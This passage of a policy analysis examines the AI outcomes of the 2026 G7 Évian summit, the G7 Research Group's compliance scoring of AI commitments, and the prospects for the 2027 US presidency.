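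The G7 leaders also continued the Kananaskis work on AI adoption. They were preparing a tool with the OECD to help small firms judge whether they are ready to use AI. A separate "vision" set out common terms for different degrees of openness, since companies use "open" both for models whose weights anyone can download and for models that come with much fuller information.

CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection AI energy impact* (2026) describes the energy impact of AI as a key sticking point with the United States, and says the ministers included it only in terms of energy consumption. The declaration does not mention climate or emissions. The copy on the Japanese government's website has two stray square brackets in the passage on energy systems. Diplomats use such brackets to mark wording not yet agreed, so the negotiators were probably still working on that passage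 very late.

### Why the leaders left out the Hiroshima Process

Tanner and colleagues report the omission but do not explain it, and no one involved in the drafting has done so publicly. The explanations below are therefore inferences from the texts and from reporting on the summit.

The leaders may have left the process to their digital ministers. This fits France's choice of separate statements over a general communiqué, and the wording of the AI paragraph, much of which comes from the finance ministers' communiqué of 19 May. The paragraph does cite earlier work by name, but that work is a G7 central banks' report on quantum technologies, which also comes from the finance side. It would have been odd for finance officials to cite a questionnaire run for the digital ministers.

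A division of labour would not have prevented the leaders from mentioning the Hiroshima process, however. They mentioned it in 2024 and 2025, when ministers and the OECD were doing the work. In their call on minors, they also welcomed the principles that the digital ministers had adopted on 29 May, the same day as the declaration backing Hiroshima. They could have added a sentence welcoming the new reporting framework.

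The second possibility is American reluctance, and there is good evidence that it shaped the summit as a whole. Chatham House reports that France invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa came. The dispute over energy shows that the United States also bargained hard over the wording on AI.

The evidence that Washington objected to the Hiroshima process itself is much weaker. Since Trump's return, the United States had accepted favourable references to the process or its reporting framework at Kananaskis, in Montréal and in Paris. The framework is voluntary, and several American companies already used it. American reluctance therefore better explains the absence of a broader statement on AI, in which a reference to Hiroshima would naturally have fitted.

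The dispute over access could also have left no room for other topics. techpartner.news gave the "trusted partners" talks as much prominence as the pledge. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a late-July Brookings dialogue said many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, still wanted reassurance about their access to American models. The Hiroshima reports could not have provided that reassurance, because they give governments no right to access a model.

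But the finance ministers had settled much of the paragraph's wording in May, before the Anthropic directive arrived on 12 June. The leaders also put nothing about access in its place. The dispute probably influenced the discussions at Évian more than the text.

The most likely explanation is that AI reached the leaders' text through the finance ministers, at a summit where American reluctance had already ruled out a general text on AI. This assessment would change if drafts showed that someone proposed a reference to Hiroshima and the United States removed it, but no such drafts are public.

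The omission has not stopped the Hiroshima Process, because the OECD has kept publishing company reports and does not need the leaders' permission to do so. The omission may matter more in 2027, when the United States sets the G7's agenda. Governments that want to keep the process on that agenda will have to cite the ministers' declaration from Paris or what the leaders accepted earlier at Kananaskis.

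## Whether G7 promises on AI are kept

G7 governments have mostly kept the AI promises that outside researchers have checked. The G7 Research Group's seven scores for AI promises average 91%, compared with 78% for promises on all subjects since 1975. But the group has checked only a small share of the AI promises, and some of those it checked were very easy to keep. Most of what the leaders requested at Évian is just as easy to do.

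### How the scoring works

The G7 Research Group, which John Kirton directs, is a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto. Its volunteers have scored G7 summits since 1996, using public information. They follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026).

Coders first search the leaders' texts for commitments. A sentence has to pass five tests:

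- It contains a distinct action or goal.
- It is precise enough to measure.
- Its wording binds the governments politically.
- It concerns the future.
- It binds the members themselves, or bodies they control.

Whether a statement passes the third test often depends on its verb. "Commit", "will" and "intend to" count, "welcome" and "urge" do not, and "encourage" counts only sometimes. Coders generally count two different actions joined by "and" as two commitments, which helps explain how one summit can produce hundreds.

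The analysts choose about 20 of these as priority commitments and check what each member did before the next summit. They count the EU as a member, so they score eight. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for failure. It also gets −1 if the analysts find no evidence either way.

To turn an average score into a percentage, the group adds 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100. A score of 50% can therefore mean that half the members kept a promise and half broke it, or that all eight partly kept it.

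#### A worked example

At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized companies, including support for access to computing power. To check whether they kept this promise, analysts would look for spending such as Canada's AI for Growth programme. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a list from Canada's industry department (ISED), puts the programme's funding at $174 million over three years.

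van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave +1 to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU, and 0 to Japan and the United States. The scores add up to 6, so the average is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives 0.875, or 88%.

A government can keep a promise to "sustain" something by doing no more than before, but Japan and the United States still fell short.

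### The record on AI

The leaders made their first AI commitments at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) lists four assessments of AI promises, averaging 92%. The table adds one from Apulia and two from Kananaskis. The last column comes from Kirton's July 2026 assessment of Évian. Its averages differ slightly from those in the group's annual reports because it covers more commitments for some years.

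| Summit | AI promise | Score | All subjects, same summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | Promote training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% | 76% |
| Biarritz 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance work on AI and share research | 100% | 76% |
| Cornwall 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open and human-centric approach | 94% | 86% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | One of six AI commitments | 100% | 94% |
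| Apulia 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by smaller firms | 88% | 80% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | 80% |

AI promises scored about seven points higher than other promises from the same summits, which average 84% (last column). That is about half their lead over the 78% average, but the comparison is fairer because the 78% includes decades before AI was on the agenda, when scores were often much lower.

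Kirton concludes from the first four scores that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise together. Those scores cover only four of the 57 AI commitments he counts from 2018 to 2024, which is weak support for so broad a conclusion.

Scores by country are available for the three most recent promises. The last column of the next table gives Scott's averages for 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects, including AI and quantum technologies.

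| Member | AI at work (2024) | AI for smaller firms (2025) | AI in energy (2025) | Digital subjects overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | 86% |
| France | 0 | +1 | +1 | 76% |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | 76% |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 | 51% |
| Japan | +1 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | 0 | 90% |
| United States | +1 | 0 | +1 | 76% |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 | 88% |

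Italy has a perfect score on AI but the lowest score on digital subjects as a whole, which suggests that three AI promises are too few to rank countries. Scott puts the average for digital subjects at 74%, slightly below the average for all subjects. Her figures for individual countries average about 77%, so the true gap may be smaller.

### What the scores can miss

The analysts score governments on whether they acted, regardless of whether the action worked. Speeches, attendance at meetings and shared information can count as evidence under the Global Governance Program's rules. The analysts also don't have to show that the summit caused the action, so a government can get credit for a conference it would have held anyway.

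This matters most for promises to talk. A government can keep a promise to discuss cyberattacks on banks just by holding a meeting, but many meetings may not be enough to keep a promise to reduce the attacks. The leaders' Biarritz promise to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work on AI scored 100%.

The group has tried to correct for this. In March 2026 Kirton added a method to the manual that halves the scores of commitments with low ambition. These commitments require either no more than before or only weak actions, such as considering a subject or attending a meeting. The method lowered the interim Kananaskis average from 75% to 61%. The 12 ambitious commitments averaged 78%, and the eight low-ambition ones averaged 35% after halving.

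The manual presents these two figures as a paradox, since governments seem to keep hard promises better than easy ones. Most of the gap comes from the halving, because the eight easy promises must have averaged about 70% before it. Still, they did no better than the hard ones, and at the 1996 Lyon summit the ambitious commitments also scored higher, 78% to 60%. Governments can easily neglect easy promises, perhaps because nobody is waiting for a result.

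Assessing only some of a summit's commitments can leave out its most important decision. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) assessed 20 of 653 commitments, and none of the 20 was about AI. The group's main report on Hiroshima therefore has no score for the leaders' order to start the Hiroshima Process. The 100% score in Kirton's list presumably comes from a separate assessment.

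Secrecy can make scores too low. If the G7 Cyber Expert Group privately warned central banks about a flaw in payment software, the analysts would find no evidence of it and might record a failure.

The counts also depend heavily on judgement. The day after the summit, Kirton found 182 commitments in the nine Évian statements, including 21 in the growth statement. By late July, Kirton had reduced these figures to 172 and 16. The count for the call on minors fell from 14 to 10, while the count for cancer rose from 13 to 18. The statements had not changed, so small differences in counts between summits mean little.

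### The Évian requests under the same method

Kirton finds no AI commitments at Évian beyond minors' safety, a stricter reading than the group's own rules and past practice support. The Global Governance Program gives "we ask our energy ministers to" as an example of wording in a commitment, and Kirton's list of AI commitments from Hiroshima includes one telling ministers to hold discussions on generative AI. By that standard, the Évian request to finance ministers and central bank governors should count too.

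The request to the Cyber Expert Group could count as two commitments, since sharing information and identifying best practices are different actions. The sentence on dialogue between cybersecurity agencies is borderline because it relies on the word "encourage". On a generous reading, the AI paragraph therefore contains three or four commitments. Four would be a quarter of the growth statement's 16 commitments and about 2% of the summit's 172. Kirton's first count put those totals at 21 and 182.

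Kirton may have counted AI requests as commitments without listing them under AI. His breakdown by subject puts all 16 commitments from the growth statement under macroeconomics, so an AI request in that statement would not appear as an AI commitment.

"Discuss" and "dialogue" would probably rank as low ambition. "Enhance" is on the manual's list of ambitious verbs, although the leaders weakened it with "as appropriate". The table applies the three-point scale to each request, with illustrative thresholds.

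| Request | Full compliance (+1) | Partial compliance (0) | Failure (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers and governors discuss AI | The member takes part in talks on AI's opportunities and risks, including productivity and jobs | It takes part in talks on cyber risk only | It takes no part, or there is no evidence |
| Cyber experts share more information | Its officials share more than they did before the summit | They agree on how to share but have not started | There is no evidence of new sharing |
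| Cyber experts identify best practices | It helps the group agree on new advice about frontier AI | The group is still drafting | There is no sign of work |
| Cybersecurity agencies talk to other G7 groups | Its agency holds further talks with them | It has agreed to talks | There is no sign of contact |

The October talks in Bangkok would already earn the members at least a 0 on the first request. A member could score 100% on all four requests without preventing an attack, reaching an agreement or giving an ally access to a model.

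The group may never score these requests. Its analysts try to choose priority commitments roughly in proportion to each statement's share of the total, so the growth statement would get about two of 20. They could easily choose both from the passages on trade imbalances and energy, which take up much more of the text.

### Verdicts on the summit

Kirton calls Évian a "strong performance", which is an A− on his scale. His grade covers every subject, from Ukraine to Ebola, and is based partly on attendance, the number of commitments and the creation of new bodies. He awarded it six weeks after the summit, too early for it to reflect compliance. He compares Évian's 172 commitments with 150 at Kananaskis and a long-run average of 154. The leaders made between 429 and 698 at each of the four summits from 2021 to 2024, so Évian looks productive mainly in comparison with Kananaskis, the previous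 summit with Trump.

Kirton's verdict on AI is negative, so his "strong" is not a judgement on the AI pledge. He finds that the leaders neither went beyond nor reaffirmed the 70 commitments on AI and quantum technologies from Kananaskis.

Bitter, who writes for the same group, is much more positive. He accepts that the share of digital commitments fell from 47% at Kananaskis, but argues that their substance "more than compensated" for the smaller number. He attributes the fall largely to the high total number of commitments and the prominence of geopolitical and economic crises.

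The rise in total commitments from 150 to 172 explains very little of the drop in the digital share. If the leaders had made 70 digital commitments again, the share would still have been 41%. The ten commitments on minors make up 6% of the total, and adding four from the AI paragraph would raise that to 8%.

Bitter's case for substance is even weaker. It relies partly on his misreading of the sentence about minors' safety. He also writes that the leaders agreed to "rely on" the Cyber Expert Group, but they only asked it to do more "as appropriate". The AI executives' attendance was new, but it led to no commitment in the texts.

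Chatham House judges that France achieved as much as anyone could reasonably expect, but that this fell well short of what the world needs. It points out that the leaders did not address stronger public rules for AI, or many countries' wish to control how they use American and Chinese digital products. The texts support this reading better than Bitter's.

Its explanation, that Trump limits what the group can do, needs a qualification. At Kananaskis he accepted a statement devoted to AI, with 47 commitments by Kirton's count, mostly about getting people to use the technology. His presence seems to prevent the group from agreeing on common rules for AI more than it prevents the group from addressing AI at all.

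Chatham House also suggests that France could have published extra declarations with the other members and partner countries, without asking the United States to sign. Macron tried something similar in November with the Paris Call, but neither Germany nor Italy had signed by the day after its launch, so American reluctance is not the only obstacle. The think tank's longer-term idea, an alliance of market economies without the United States or China, would exclude the home countries of most leading AI developers.

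The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) concentrates on who took part in the summit. It describes the AI executives as quasi-diplomatic players, "almost on a level with national leaders", and warns that such arrangements raise questions about legitimacy and representation. It acknowledges that the summit created no formal institutional arrangements.

The comparison of the executives with national leaders goes too far. The executives attended lunch, but the leaders' nine statements adopted none of their proposals for a testing forum or a standards body. The Policy Center for the New South also sees a move from separate national rules towards a harmonised framework for protecting minors, but in their call to protect minors the leaders repeatedly deferred to national laws and circumstances.

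Its concern about legitimacy applies more strongly to what comes after the lunch. In the growth statement, the leaders gave technology companies a continuing place in official talks about AI and jobs. A company can influence those talks for years with much less public attention than it had at Évian.

### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency about halfway between the two summits, so American officials will organise the group's work during the second half of the period in which the other members can carry out the Évian requests.

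In December 2025 Kirton predicted that technology, centred on AI, would be one of Trump's main priorities for the 2027 summit. He based this partly on Trump's plans for the G20, where technology was one of three priorities. He made the prediction six months before Washington cut off allied access to Anthropic's models, but that dispute gives the other members more reason to want AI on the agenda.

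The American record on G7 promises is mixed. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) put US compliance with the Apulia commitments at 95% in December 2024, under President Biden, and 75% by May 2025, after Trump had returned. The United States still got full marks for the promise on AI in the workplace. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave it 73% for the Kananaskis commitments, with one full and one partial score on AI. The Trump administration has apparently been more willing to act on AI than on many other G7 subjects, at least when the promise was about using AI.

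The Évian requests leave the next host, the United States, almost complete freedom. It could satisfy the first request by putting AI on the agenda of one finance ministers' meeting. Because the requests set no deadline, it could also drop the subject.

A more ambitious host could ask the finance ministers and cyber experts to report to the 2027 summit. Leaders would then have to look at the results. At Évian, they promised this kind of follow-up only on cancer. Washington could also respond to the request for information sharing by giving allied cyber officials its assessments of new models before release. It might ask for something in return, such as tighter security around the models or limits on passing information to other countries. This would turn a vague request into something close to the "trusted partners" scheme, with the United States setting the terms.

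Trump's handling of the G20 suggests a more modest outcome. Kirton describes plans for a stripped-down Miami summit in December 2026, with few ministerial meetings and a short agenda. If Trump runs the G7 the same way, the cyber work has the best chance of continuing, because the US Treasury already helps to lead it and American banks benefit from it. The discussion of productivity and jobs would be easier to drop because it has no such sponsor in the text.
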